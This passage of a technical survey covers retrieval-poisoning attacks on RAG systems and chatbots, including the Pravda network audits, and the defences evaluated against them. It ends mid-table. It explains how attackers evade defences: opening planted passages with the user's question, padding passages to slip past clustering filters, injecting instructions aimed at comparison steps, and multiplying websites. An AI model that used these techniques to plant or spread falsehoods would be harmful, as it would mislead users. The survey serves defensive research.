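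PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 11% of questions in the expanded set, at a poison share of 48%, whereas in Zou and colleagues' test on NQ, two poisoned passages out of five succeeded on 76%. Most of the other passages in the expanded set directly gave the correct answer, which supports the earlier conclusion that only passages that answer the question compete strongly with the poisoned ones. The two tests also used different models, and the false passages that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the benchmark were relatively weak. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, success on the original NQ set rose from 62% to 84%.

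The standard question sets resemble the library question more than the Jordan one. For most of the target questions in the original NQ set, only one of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so the high success rates usually reported apply mainly to barely covered questions. The expanded sets may instead understate the attack's success. Thirty ordinary web pages would probably protect a question less than thirty of these passages did, because honest pages seldom open with the user's exact words.

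Retrieving more passages helped little on the original NQ set, as in Zou and colleagues' tests. On the expanded sets, a larger k brought in more poisoned passages but also more correct ones, and most attacks did no better. The exception was CorruptRAG, whose success on the medium expansion of NQ increased with k.

A planted passage also has no effect if the system doesn't search. FLARE, one design in the benchmark, drafts an answer from what the model learned in training and retrieves passages only if the model gives that draft a low probability. It resisted the attacks well because it often skipped retrieval. This protects answers to questions the model can already answer, but obscure questions are more likely to trigger a search.

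The original NQ set was a harder test of the seven defences, since nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned. PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed at 60% to 62% with three of them, one that rewords the question, one that filters by perplexity and one that checks for unusual embeddings. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which have the model use its own knowledge as well as the passages, lowered it only to 57% and 58%. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and combines the results, halved it to 31%.

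TrustRAG reduced it to 5% by filtering out groups of similar passages and having the model use its own knowledge alongside the rest. But it often removed every retrieved passage, even when none were poisoned. In most settings, its accuracy under attack was more than 20% below that of an undefended system without an attack.

### The Pravda network

On the live web, an attacker usually can't know which questions users will ask, but can publish in bulk and hope that some of the material matches them. The Pravda network, which is separate from the Russian news site Pravda.ru, appears to work this way. Its roughly 150 websites republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites,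 and the nonprofit suspects that their real purpose is to influence AI models.

The most widely cited evidence that this works is *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, a March 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It worded each request in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a deliberate attempt to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and the rest did neither.

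One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. One of them cited three articles, all from the same Pravda site.

The 33% figure does not measure the network's own influence. Only 56 responses linked to a Pravda article with a false claim, and some of these refuted the claim. So at least 95 of the 151 responses that repeated a claim contained no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the network may have influenced more answers than the links show. But the network copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claims in the original sources.

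### Questions that few other sites answer

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

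| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claim | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claim from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Zelensky banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 |
| Detail found only in pro-Kremlin sources | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 |

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious.

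The answers that cited Pravda were mostly not the ones that supported false claims. Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. In about ten others, the chatbot presented the network's version as one of several conflicting reports, which makes a false claim look disputed.

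The researchers conclude that the citations reflect gaps in information rather than successful manipulation. If manipulation worked, they argue, chatbots would cite Pravda sites on all kinds of questions. This is a reasonable test of whether the network has changed what models learn in training, but a weak test of whether it has manipulated retrieval. Even if the network published equally heavily on every topic, its poison share would be high only where H is small, so its citations would still cluster on obscure questions. A data void makes it easier for planted passages to reach the reader, but someone still has to publish them. An article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, likewise finds the results compatible with NewsGuard's.

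Both audits scored answers and links, so neither shows what share of the passages reaching the reader were poisoned. According to Alyukov and colleagues' *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025), the chatbots also decided whether to search the web.

A claim that starts on a little-read site can also move to a more prominent one. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites. A retriever that doesn't return the original site may then return the Wikipedia article, making the claim appear to have a second source.

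### Cases from 2026

Newer chatbots still repeat such claims when little else is available. The Global Disinformation Index commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). The questions were about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers about contested or false claims, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128.

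The models differed more in how they presented the claim. Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of these answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. The questions came from data voids, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim, but noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the ministry and that it could find no independent confirmation. It traced several reports to one origin without being prompted by a label. Across eight attempts at the same question, Mistral's answers ranged from saying there was no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

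GDI also had Claude search with 191 sites excluded. In 34 comparable cases, at least one of those sites appeared in the search results 30 times without the exclusions and once with them. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change (10 without the exclusions and 13 with them). The sample is small, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that blocking Pravda sites would leave the same claims available elsewhere.

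In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a larger test, with 3,000 answers from five models, on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reported that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. In September, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots also pass on material from sanctioned Russian state media, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

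### Agents that read shared reports

False reports can also multiply without further work by the attacker when AI agents write reports that other agents use. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) simulated networks of twelve agents that prepared briefings about events or supplies, starting from a misleading report. The agents were not trying to deceive anyone, but 21 of the 90 reports they published contained wrong values marked as verified, and later agents could read those reports.

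In the same November study, Boots also tested whether the number of publishers matters. An agent received three reports that all relied on one unsupported claim. It wrongly marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases when one publisher had issued all three reports, and in 47 of 60 when they came from several publishers. The difference was not statistically significant.

An attacker who has already placed three reports may therefore gain little by putting a different name on each. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeated text matters more than the number of sources. But the test had limited ability to detect an effect, because the agents failed on every event briefing in both conditions and only the supply briefings could show a difference. Boots also used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and always supplied three reports, so the result doesn't show whether three reports persuade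 more than one.

When a correction named both the discredited source and the later reports that relied on it, 29 of 360 decisions remained wrong, compared with 52 when it named only the source.

Hu, He and colleagues (November 2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied agreement among agents that read the same posts. Their attack selects true statements about a news event and arranges them to suggest a rumour that none of them establishes. In an example from the 2014 hostage crisis in a Sydney café, one post mentioned hostages, another gave a count of 13 people, and an agent concluded that there were 13 hostages.

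The researchers tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six events. Twelve models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. For each rumour, five instances of the same model read the posts, and the researchers tried two ways of reaching a joint decision. A majority vote accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that received the posts and all five analyses accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

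Agreement among five analysts adds little evidence when they have all read the same misleading posts. The judge could reread the posts, but it also usually accepted the rumour. Acceptance peaked at intermediate feed lengths and then declined, so more posts did not always increase acceptance.

Every post in this attack is true and only the conclusion lacks support, so the poison share is zero and a filter that removes false passages would leave the posts in place. Hu and colleagues instead told four models whether any single post directly established the claim, which raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

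## Defences that let the majority of passages decide

An operator can have the language model answer from each passage separately and then combine the results, so each poisoned passage can change only one of the answers being combined. The attacker then needs more poisoned passages than there are honest passages that answer the question.

A related defence, answer redundancy, searches again with rephrased versions of the question and gives an answer more weight if many of the passages contain it. This helps only if the planted passages don't also match the rephrased questions, but PoisonedRAG's passages usually matched them.

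### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. Its system, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group. The language model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. The system ignores the "I don't know" replies and combines the rest.

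For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG picks the option with the most votes. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for combining them.

The first method extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A passage that repeats "1998" fifty times still adds only one to the count. The system keeps a keyword if its count is at least

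$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The reader then gets the question and the remaining keywords in alphabetical order, without the passages or the counts, and writes the final answer.

The second method combines the passages while the model writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). RobustRAG calculates these probabilities separately for each passage and adds them up, much as Lewis and colleagues' original design did, but with equal weight for every passage. No probability can exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the token with the highest total leads by more than a set margin, the system writes it, and otherwise it writes the token the model would have chosen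 without any passages.

The guarantee is easiest to follow for a plain vote. Suppose k′ of the k retrieved passages are poisoned. Among the k − k′ honest passages that remain, let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the result if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

because each poisoned passage can add only one vote to the runner-up. This holds whatever the poisoned passages contain, wherever they rank, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

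For free-text answers, the researchers work out every set of keywords, or every next token, that the attacker could cause, and generate the answer each would lead to. They certify a question only if all these answers are correct. This requires knowing the correct answer and which passages are honest, so certification measures the defence's strength on test questions, and an operator can't use it to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

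Xiang and colleagues tested the system with ten Google results per question, one of them poisoned. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 80% of the time against an undefended Mistral 7B and 15% of the time against the keyword method. The defended system answered 72% of the questions correctly under this attack. Its certified accuracy, which holds for any single poisoned passage, was only 38%, so its accuracy against the strongest possible attack lies between 38% and 72%. Certified accuracy fell as the number of poisoned passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten were poisoned.

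### When the attacker wins the vote

The limit of five in ten applies only if every unpoisoned passage answers the question. The table shows a plain vote on the birth year of the basketball player Michael Jordan, with seven unpoisoned passages and three poisoned ones.

| Honest passages giving 1963 | Honest passages giving the attacker's year | Honest passages with no answer | Poisoned passages | Final vote |
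|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 to 3 for 1963 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 to 2 for the attacker |

In the second row, the attacker chose 1956, the year an honest passage gives for Professor Jordan. The correct year leads by three votes before the attack, so three poisoned passages are enough to force a tie. In the third row, 70% of the retrieved passages are honest, but the attacker wins because five of the honest passages have no vote.

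The breakdown point of a vote is the smallest poison share with which an attacker can at least force a tie. Suppose that a fraction s of the honest passages answer the question, all of them correctly. At a poison share of ρ, the attacker has ρ of the passages on one side and the honest passages supply s(1 − ρ) on the other. The two are equal when

$$\rho = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If every honest passage answers the question, s is 1 and the breakdown point is one half. In practice s is usually much smaller. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, measured what share of Google results for three sets of questions contained the correct answer word for word. The averages were 31% for NQ, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. The corresponding breakdown points are 24%, 21% and 16%, so on a typical question two or three poisoned passages out of ten would be enough to outnumber those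 with the correct answer. The true breakdown points may be higher, because a word-for-word search misses correct answers in other wording, or lower, because the calculation assumes that no honest passage supports a wrong answer.

Unlike a plain vote, RobustRAG's keyword method keeps every answer supported by enough passages to reach a threshold, which can help either a false or a correct answer survive in the minority. With the default settings, the threshold never exceeds three, so a false answer with three poisoned passages behind it always stays, even when seven clean passages contradict it. In the three-to-two case, the threshold is one and both years stay. The reader model then chooses between "1963" and "1998" without being given the number of passages that supported each, so its parametric knowledge may decide the answer. An answer from a single poisoned passage is removed only if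 at least six passages answer the question. Higher thresholds would remove more false answers, but also correct answers that only one or two passages contain.

Retrieving more passages adds votes from unpoisoned ones, but Xiang and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks beyond ten passages because lower-ranked passages add little relevant information. Larger groups give the model more context for each answer. Compared with an undefended system, the second method lost 7 percentage points of accuracy with one passage per group and none with three. But with three per group, ten passages form only four groups, and three poisoned passages can corrupt three of them.

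Answering from each passage separately also works poorly for questions that require facts from two passages, since neither is enough alone. The researchers suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and running the defence on each.

RobustRAG has the model read each passage separately, but this does not make the passages independent evidence. Three copies of one news report still count as three votes, so Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independent votes, does not support RobustRAG's majority count.

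### ReliabilityRAG

Shen and colleagues wanted a vote that kept more of the original text than a list of keywords does and also used the order of the search results. They argue that a defence should trust the top results more than the lower ones, because search engines have defended against manipulation for more than two decades and getting a page to the top is difficult.

ReliabilityRAG also begins by having the reader answer from each passage separately, and drops the passages that produce "I don't know". A second, smaller language model then compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. If the probability exceeds 50%, the system records a contradiction between the two passages.

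The result is a graph in which each passage is a point and each contradiction is a line between two points. The system looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them (a maximum independent set), which is the largest group of passages whose answers are all compatible. For up to 20 passages, a computer can check every possible group (at most about a million) within milliseconds. The reader then writes the final answer from the full text of the selected passages.

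Search rank matters only when two groups are the same size. The system then picks the group containing the highest-ranked passage. If both groups contain that passage, it compares them on the next one. Suppose passages 1 and 4 give 1963, passages 2 and 3 give 1998, and the others give no date. The groups are tied, and 1963 wins because its group contains the top result. If passage 5 also gives 1998, the false group has three members and wins, even though the top result gives 1963. The breakdown point is therefore nearly the same as in a plain vote.

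One of the guarantee's two versions applies when the model that compares the answers makes no mistakes and all the honest answers are compatible. The system then selects exactly the honest passages whenever they are in the majority. Here too, only passages that answer the question count towards the majority.

The second version allows for mistakes but applies only when at most one fifth of the passages are poisoned. The probability that a poisoned passage enters the selected set falls exponentially as the number of passages grows. The permitted rate of false contradictions between honest passages also falls, and must be below 6.25% with eight honest passages and below 0.625% with eighty. The proof also assumes that mistakes on different pairs are independent, but an attacker who finds wording that evades the comparison once could reuse it in every poisoned passage.

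Simulations are more informative for small retrieved sets. In their simulations, Shen and colleagues assumed that the comparison wrongly found a contradiction in 5% of pairs of honest passages and missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and poisoned passages. The risk of selecting a poisoned passage stayed close to zero with up to about three poisoned passages in a set of ten, or seven in a set of twenty.

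They also tested the system on real questions, with one poisoned passage among ten. To strengthen the attack, they repeated the false text inside the passage, ten times for questions and three times for biographies. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Question scores are percentages of correct answers, and biography scores are another model's ratings out of 100.

| System | Questions, no attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked tenth | Biographies, no attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked tenth |
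|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 45 | 55 | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 67 | 68 | 61 | 61 | 65 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 79 | 80 |

Both defences resisted the attack, and ReliabilityRAG also kept nearly all of the undefended system's quality when there was no attack. The difference in quality was largest for biographies, because a list of keywords is a poor basis for a page of text.

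Results with several poisoned passages are harder to interpret. When the four lowest-ranked of ten passages contained an injected instruction, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. But for this test, the researchers had replaced every passage that lacked the correct answer with a rewording of one that contained it. Six passages therefore supported the correct answer against four poisoned ones, and some of the six were paraphrased copies. With the original search results, usually only two or three passages would have supported the correct answer.

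For larger retrieved sets, Shen and colleagues use rank more heavily. Their system draws 20 random pairs from 50 passages, favouring the top-ranked ones, and has the reader model answer from each pair. It then looks for the largest group of compatible answers. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time when the poisoned passage was at rank 50 and about 22% of the time when it was at rank 1. The rank 1 figure was higher than with RobustRAG, which ignores rank.

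This defence therefore works only as well as the ranking. In the tests, the researchers reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, and placed the poisoned passages at chosen ranks. The results show how much damage a poisoned passage does at each rank, but not how hard it is for an attacker to reach that rank. In a company's own collection, an attacker can often reach the top by starting the passage with the question. Shen and colleagues suggest using other signals in these collections, such as how senior a document's author is or how often people open it.

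They also tried an attack on the comparison step. An instruction in the poisoned passage made the reader answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer and B the false one. The comparison model rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A", so the instruction raised the passage's chance of selection from 61% to 72% when it was at rank 1. Accuracy did not fall, since the reader usually chose A when other passages supported it. An attacker could also write a passage that seems harmless on its own and misleads only alongside others. The researchers acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this case, which matters because their final step puts the selected passages together in one prompt.

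ReliabilityRAG assumes that there is one consistent majority. When a question has several correct answers, it tends to keep the best-supported one and discard the others.

### Limiting passages without separate answers

Answering from every passage takes extra computation, which other researchers have tried to avoid. *PRA-RAG* uses the passages' embeddings to represent each possible group of passages as a point in space. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these points and contains more than half of the points. The reader model receives a weighted average of the embeddings from the group at the centre. On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded on 1%.

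Its guarantee limits how far an attacker can move this average, provided that most of the groups contain no poisoned passage. This is weaker than a guarantee about the answer, because two passages that differ only in a birth year can have almost the same embedding. The argument that the central group is clean also assumes that clean and poisoned passages are far enough apart in the embedding space.

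*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) keeps all the passages in one prompt but stops the model from drawing on one passage when it processes another. Normally, the model's representation of each token draws on all the tokens before it, so a poisoned passage can alter how the model represents an unpoisoned passage that follows. With this method, the tokens of the question and the answer can still draw on every passage.

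The method substantially reduced attack success in tests with three small open models. It consistently beat two earlier defences when there was one poisoned passage, and when there were several it worked best combined with a filter. Accuracy without an attack fell at first, but a short round of extra training restored it. Unlike a vote, the method doesn't limit how much one passage can influence the answer. It also requires access to the model's internals, so operators who rent a closed model cannot use it.

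For long answers, a system can compare individual claims instead of whole passages. It keeps the claims that several passages support, and answers from parametric knowledge if the retrieved evidence is too inconsistent. This defence too can fail if an attacker plants the same false claim in several passages.

### When agreement favours the attacker

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that measures agreement in two ways, and shows how both measures fail. The first stage screens documents for signs of poisoning. The second gives each retrieved passage a trust score and drops those that score too low. In the third, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 each answer from the remaining passages, and the system accepts an answer if at least two models agree. Otherwise, it discards the least trusted third of the passages and the models vote once more.

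The trust score includes a measure of consistency, the share of a passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages. The researchers at first expected this measure to favour honest passages until half of the passages were poisoned. In their measurements, it began to favour poisoned passages when these made up 21% of the total on NQ, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO.

The score counts shared words rather than passages, and an attacker's passages tend to share more vocabulary than honest passages by different authors because they all support the same claim. On NQ, a single poisoned passage out of five is close to the turning point. Honest MS-MARCO passages are unusually similar because many are short web texts with standard wording. Mohanty and colleagues tried to predict the turning point from these similarities, but their formula failed on MS-MARCO, so an operator would have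 to measure the turning point for each collection.

They then tested the panel by setting the number of poisoned passages directly. The attacker had learned to evade the first stage, so only the trust score and the panel remained to defend against it. The table gives the results for 100 NQ questions.

| Poisoned passages among five | Attack success rate | Average agreement in the panel |
|---|---|---|
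| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The three models agreed most when all the passages were false. Agreement fell as the first four poisoned passages were added, and rose again only when no true passage was left. The table therefore shows that agreement reflects whether the passages are consistent with one another, and is high both when they are all true and when they are all false. This differs slightly from the conclusion of Mohanty and colleagues that agreement goes with error.

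The panel used models from three companies, but their votes were not independent because all three models read the same passages. Mohanty and colleagues therefore consider RobustRAG's approach, which generates an answer from each passage separately, sounder than their own panel. Separate answers would not help if all five passages were poisoned, but they would stop one false passage from influencing every vote.

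The complete defence reduced attack success on NQ from 79% to 1% against the original PoisonedRAG passages. Nearly all of this reduction came from the first stage, which checked each document for the user's exact question. When the attacker left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title, all 500 poisoned documents passed. Attack success on NQ was then 62% with the defence and 56% without it, and on HotpotQA it was 85% with the defence and 86% without it. These figures overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the poisoned documents carried a label that lowered their trust scores.

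It is unclear why the defence made things worse on NQ. The researchers blame the second vote, which they say discarded honest passages that had received low trust scores. But in the controlled test, the second vote discarded no honest passages when three or more of the five passages were poisoned. It discarded them most often when there was no attack. This happened on 11 of 100 questions, because the models had worded the same answer differently. Another possible cause is that the weaker models outvoted the strongest. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out the contradiction, while the other two repeated the false claim.

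Mohanty and colleagues propose a consistency measure that would still work when most passages are poisoned, and a limit on how many passages can come from one source. They also propose filtering passages by origin before measuring consistency, and using cryptographic signatures to stop attackers from faking a trusted origin. They have not tested these remedies.

### An audit that checks for support

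Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, start by observing that a model may detect a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. When they prompted an undefended model to check for contradictions before answering, attack success on two datasets fell only from 34% to 24%. In their system, the model that writes the answer never receives the retrieved text.

One model reads the passages and turns them into short factual claims. An auditor then gives each claim a risk score:

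$$R = I \times (1 - S)$$

I is the claim's influence, measured by how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. S is its support, the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a score above 0.65. Another model decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient and consistent enough to answer the question, and a final model uses them to write the answer.

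Suppose a false claim has an influence of 0.9. If no other document supports it, its risk is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. If the attacker plants more passages and half of the related claims then agree with it, its risk falls to 0.45 and it passes. A support of 0.28 would be enough, so a false claim can pass this audit without being in the majority, though the later check for conflicts may still stop it. A true claim with the same influence that appears in only one document also gets a risk of 0.9.

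With one poisoned document per question, the system reduced average attack success across five datasets from 27.5% to 2.1%, while the rate with RobustRAG was 14.3%. The samples were small, about 50 questions per dataset, and the results varied. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, attack success was 2.0% in the main test but 26.5% in a repeat with 100 questions.

The system also declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack. When it did answer, it was right more often than the undefended system, so its share of correct answers across all questions was only slightly lower, at about 49% compared with 53%. For a medical or financial service, fewer wrong answers may be worth the refusals. The refusal rate was highest on HotpotQA, at 60%, because the system extracts claims from each document separately and misses answers that combine two documents.

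When Yu and colleagues planted several false documents that supported one another, 70.3% got past the auditor and 63.3% got through the whole system. They accept that if an attacker controls all the retrieved passages, no check confined to those passages can distinguish coordinated falsehoods from real agreement. They propose adding outside information, such as the source's reputation, a verified database or signed documents. The auditor can take such further checks into account.

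The auditor can also use its parametric knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible. In tests on SciFact, this reduced the success rate of coordinated false documents from 46.9% to 26.5%. The check is likely to help least with recent or obscure facts, for which users depend most on retrieval.

Limiting each source to one vote, much as Mohanty and colleagues propose, would not require such knowledge. If the three poisoned passages in the Jordan example came from one website and the two honest ones from two others, the attacker would lose two to one instead of winning three to two. The attacker could still regain the majority by setting up more websites.

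## Detecting that agreeing passages share an origin

A vote between passages is unreliable when one party supplied several of them. If an operator can tell that some of the agreeing passages share an origin, the system can delete them all as suspicious, or keep one and count the group as a single source.

If three similar poisoned passages give 1998 as Michael Jordan's birth year and two honest ones give 1963, either deleting the similar passages or counting them as one leaves 1963 in the majority. But if three honest reprints of a news agency story give 1963 and a single poisoned passage gives 1998, deleting the reprints leaves only the false year, while counting them as one leaves a tie.

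The system can also misjudge which passages share an origin. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that treating a relayed report as a new observation counts the same evidence twice, while the opposite mistake discards evidence.

### Deleting passages that resemble one another

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, delete suspect passages. They reasoned that an attacker who generates several passages for one question and one false answer will produce texts with similar embeddings. TrustRAG therefore splits the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and looks for a tightly packed group.

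K-means produces two groups even when no passage is poisoned, so TrustRAG also measures how much wording the passages in a group share, and keeps the group if they share little. When there was no attack, this check reduced the share of unpoisoned passages deleted from about half to 15% on NQ, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO.

In a second stage, the reader model writes down what it learned about the question in training. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. The table gives attack success rates on NQ with Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved passages.

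| Planted passages per question | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering helps little against a single poisoned passage, because there is no other poisoned passage for it to resemble, so the second stage has to stop it. The complete system answered 82% to 85% of the questions correctly at every level of poisoning. However, Llama answered 70% correctly without retrieval, so this test suits a defence that can fall back on parametric knowledge.

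Zhou and colleagues also varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted passages. With four or five of them per question and Mistral Nemo 12B as the reader, attack success rose from 1% or 2% to 8% or 9%.

### Honest passages that look coordinated

A clustering filter can delete few or most of the honest passages, depending on the collection. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran their own version of TrustRAG's first stage on four collections under a PoisonedRAG attack. It deleted 1.4% of the honest passages in a medical collection, about 15% in a legal and a general one, and 66.5% in a financial one, perhaps because financial reports use much the same language.

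They also ran the released TrustRAG code on PoisonedRAG's original NQ passages. With five retrieved passages, the filter deleted 99% of the poisoned ones and left the reader model with no passages on 84 of 100 questions. All five passages were poisoned on 86 of the questions, so deleting everything was usually correct, but this is little evidence that the filter can separate false passages from true ones. In a better test, with five honest and five poisoned passages, the filter deleted 99.6% of the poisoned passages and 12.2% of the honest ones.

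Kumar and Sahaym easily evaded the filter in the medical collection by padding the short poisoned passages to a normal length with shuffled words from honest documents. The share of poisoned passages that the filter missed rose from zero to 83%. They also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences did not report how many honest passages the defence removes in its normal setting.

Deleting passages does the most damage when the model can't answer without them. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG with no attack present, using NeoQA, a set of questions about invented content that no model could have learned in training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% that the model scored with no documents. Changing the similarity threshold never brought accuracy above 13%. On HotpotQA, where the model answered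 37% of questions correctly from memory, TrustRAG removed 13% of the documents and accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%.

*GuardRAG* is a newer filter of the same kind. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into groups. It then deletes the group of three or more with the highest suspicion score:

$$S = r \times \log(n + 1) \times \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here r is the group's similarity to the question, n is its size and σ is the average distance of its passages from the group's centre. In tests with five planted passages per question, the filter removed 87% to 100% of the poisoned passages that the system retrieved and at most 10% of the clean ones.

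All of those losses of honest passages come from tests with an attack, in which the planted passages usually formed the tightest group. Without an attack, several honest pages that answer the question in similar words would get the highest suspicion score. GuardRAG caps the distance used for grouping to prevent this, but the score still rises with the passages' relevance, number and similarity, and good evidence can have all three.

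### Copying in ordinary news

Honest publishers copy one another so often that deleting every group of copies would remove a lot of accurate reporting. Metales and colleagues found near-copies of 18.9% of their news articles, using a detector that breaks the first 2,000 characters of each article into shingles, which are runs of five consecutive words. The detector measures the similarity of two articles by their Jaccard index, calculated on shingles instead of single words. Checking every pair of articles would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the detector uses a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives each shingle a number that looks random, and the detector keeps only the smallest number for each article. The probability that two articles have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index.

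Repeating this with 64 hash functions gives each article a signature of 64 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures match estimates how similar the articles are, and an index finds likely matches without checking every pair. The detector links two articles from different outlets if the estimate is at least 0.6, which means at least 39 of the 64 numbers match.

Changing one word alters up to five shingles, so most shingles survive light editing, but thorough rewording destroys nearly all of them. The researchers edited 200 articles as a local newspaper might, removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The detector linked 92% of the edited copies to their originals. When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reworded the same 200 articles, the detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

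The researchers labelled 150 linked pairs and found 123 real links and 27 false matches between pages that shared standard text, such as login notices. Ignoring lines that occur in 20 or more articles reduced the false matches to three, but also removed seven real links.

If article B matches A and C matches B, all three belong to the same chain, even if A and C are less alike. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) distinguishes co-copying, in which several sources copy one original, from transitive copying, in which a source copies a copy. A chain can contain both, and a system can count the chain once without determining who copied whom.

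### Finding rewrites by their names and numbers

A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the names, dates and figures, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to find new ones. Metales and colleagues turn this into an entity-novelty score for a later report r compared with an earlier report o:

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

The test compares the distinct names, places, dates, amounts and quotations in the first 2,500 characters of two reports. The score is the share of the later report's items that do not appear in the earlier one, and the later report counts as a copy if the score is below 0.4.

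Suppose an earlier report contains four items: Michael Jordan, 1998, Brooklyn and the Chicago Bulls. The table scores three possible later reports.

| Later report | New items | Score | Result |
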